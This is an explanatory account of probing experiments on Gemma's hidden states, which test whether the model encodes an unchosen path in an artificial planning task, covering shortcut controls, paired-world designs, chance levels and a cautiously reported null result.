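In the next experiment, Sion represented each candidate by Gemma's hidden state at the candidate's label in the prompt. The probe now identified the first state on the chosen branch with about 0.96 accuracy, and it identified the unchosen target in both members of a pair 69% of the time. This looked like a success compared with the earlier score of 0.020.

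But only two states are two steps from the start, one on each branch. Anyone who knows both labels and can identify the chosen one can get the other by elimination. Sion built a control that did this, and it scored 0.818, compared with 0.688 for the probe. The probe may not have used elimination, but its score was not evidence that the hidden state contained information about the unchosen branch. More data would not have helped, because the chosen state determined the unchosen one.

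In any study of rejected options with few alternatives, a probe that can identify the chosen option can improve its accuracy by ruling that option out. With k options, a random guess at a particular rejected option is then right with probability 1/(k − 1) instead of 1/k. This raises chance accuracy from 20% to 25% with five options and from 50% to 100% with two.

Sion also found that a control with as many parameters as the probe can still be too weak. One such control scored 0.403 on the paired target, while a simpler linear control scored 0.571, so comparing the probe with only the first control would have made it look much better than it was.

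### Paired worlds

Sion's repair was to build pairs of worlds in which the right answer switches but the information available to a shortcut does not. The unchosen branch now splits into two chains of equal length. One leads to a reward and the other is a dead end. The second world in each pair swaps them:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's choice | A | A |
| Candidates on the unchosen branch | P and Q | P and Q |
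| Candidate that leads to the reward | P | Q |

The candidates' hidden states also had to be the same in both worlds. In the "late" version of the prompt, the relevant mentions of both candidates come before the first word that differs between the worlds. Gemma's hidden states depend only on earlier text, so those for P and Q should be identical. Sion checked that they matched bit for bit in 1,000 pairs.

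A decoder that receives only the choice and the two candidates' hidden states has the same input in both worlds, so it has to give the same answer. The right answer is P in World 1 and Q in World 2, so its accuracy can't exceed 50%, however flexible it is. This rules out reconstruction by elimination without needing a control probe strong enough to find the shortcut.

The bound doesn't apply to a reader of the full prompt, who could follow the rules and be right every time. A score above the bound also wouldn't prove that the model had simulated the unchosen path. The hidden state before the answer comes after the changed rules, so it could reflect them in many ways. For example, the model could have traced the path backwards from the reward.

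In earlier versions of the pairs, one could tell which chain continued by counting how often a label appeared, so Sion lengthened the dead ends until the counts matched.

### Why chance can be 0.50 for a pair

Sion first planned to count a pair as a success if the probe was right in both worlds, and to treat 0.25 as chance. A guess between two candidates is right half the time, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the guesses are independent.

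Let d be the share of pairs in which the probe gives different answers in the two worlds. When its answers are the same, exactly one is right. When they differ, either both are right or both are wrong, and a probe with no information about the reward is equally likely to have them either way round. So

P(both right) = d/2

accuracy per world = (1 − d) × ½ + d × ½ = ½

| Probe's two answers | Both right | Accuracy per world |
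|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0% | 50% |
| Independent | 25% | 50% |
| Always different | 50% | 50% |

A probe could easily give different answers to the two prompts even if it had no information about which candidate leads to the reward. It might respond to some irrelevant effect of the difference between the prompts. When Sion simulated probes that always switched their answer but had no information about the target, every simulated study passed the original test.

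Sion changed the measure to accuracy per world, with chance at 0.50, before recording hidden states for this experiment. The new test averages the results within each family of related worlds, then compares the overall lead over 0.50 with the leads produced by randomly flipping the sign of each family's deviation from 0.50. In simulations with no real effect, its false positive rate was 2.5% for independent answers and 2.2% for opposite ones, close to the intended 2.5%.

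### What the null result means

In the first run, the accuracy for the unchosen continuation was 0.479. This time Sion had required the probe, as a positive control, to identify the first state on the chosen branch among 12 candidates with an accuracy of at least 0.80. Its accuracy was only 0.399, so Sion classified the result as inconclusive.

The control improved with more training data, from 0.394 with about 218 worlds to 0.752 with about 852. Sion therefore added 3,000 worlds, trained on 700 families, and used another 100 families to choose a layer by the control score, not by the score on the unchosen path. On a further 200 families, the probe passed its checks:

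| What the probe had to identify | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| First state on the chosen branch | 0.886 | 0.083 |
| Continuation of the chosen branch | 0.756 | 0.50 |
| Continuation of the unchosen branch, late pairs | 0.521 | 0.50 |

The 95% interval for the last result is 0.480 to 0.557 (p = 0.18). So Sion could decode the chosen path with the probe but did not detect the unchosen one.

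This failure is more informative than the first, because the probe worked on related targets. It makes a large effect unlikely for this probe at this layer and position. The interval's width implies a standard error of about 0.02, so the test would probably have detected a true accuracy of 0.56 but could easily have missed one of 0.52. Sion estimated that even a new test with 600 families would detect an advantage of 0.02 only about 35% of the time, and decided not to run it.

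The result doesn't show that Gemma has no representation of the unchosen path. Both positive controls concern the chosen branch, so they don't guarantee that the probe would be equally sensitive to the other one. The model also may not need to represent the unchosen path, since it could find the larger reward and trace it back to A or B without working out how the other branch reaches its reward.

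The order of the prompt also matters. In "early" pairs, the changed rules come before the mentions of the candidates, so the candidates' hidden states can differ between the two worlds. The probe's accuracy there was 0.703. The best control tested afterwards reached 0.517, and a decoder that received only the candidates' hidden states reached 0.445. The probe could therefore decode some information about the unchosen continuation by combining those states with the hidden state before the answer. This is consistent with the model having encoded the meaning of the rules as it processed them, and doesn't require it to have simulated a future. The early and late pairs analysed also came from different sets of families, so the gap between their accuracies, 0.703 and 0.521, isn't a clean measure of the effect of order.

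Sion found a similar contrast between the two branches. In 26 families where the candidates' hidden states were identical, accuracy for the chosen continuation was 0.712. That might mean the model makes its chosen path easier to read than the rejected one. But Sion selected this comparison after seeing the data and treats it as a hypothesis for a new study.

All of this comes from one preprint about one model, one kind of artificial task and one type of probe. Only the first experiment, which used the faulty probe, was a preregistered test on held-out data. The paired-world result is exploratory and covers only cases in which Gemma chose the right action, which it did about 72% of the time in the harder task.
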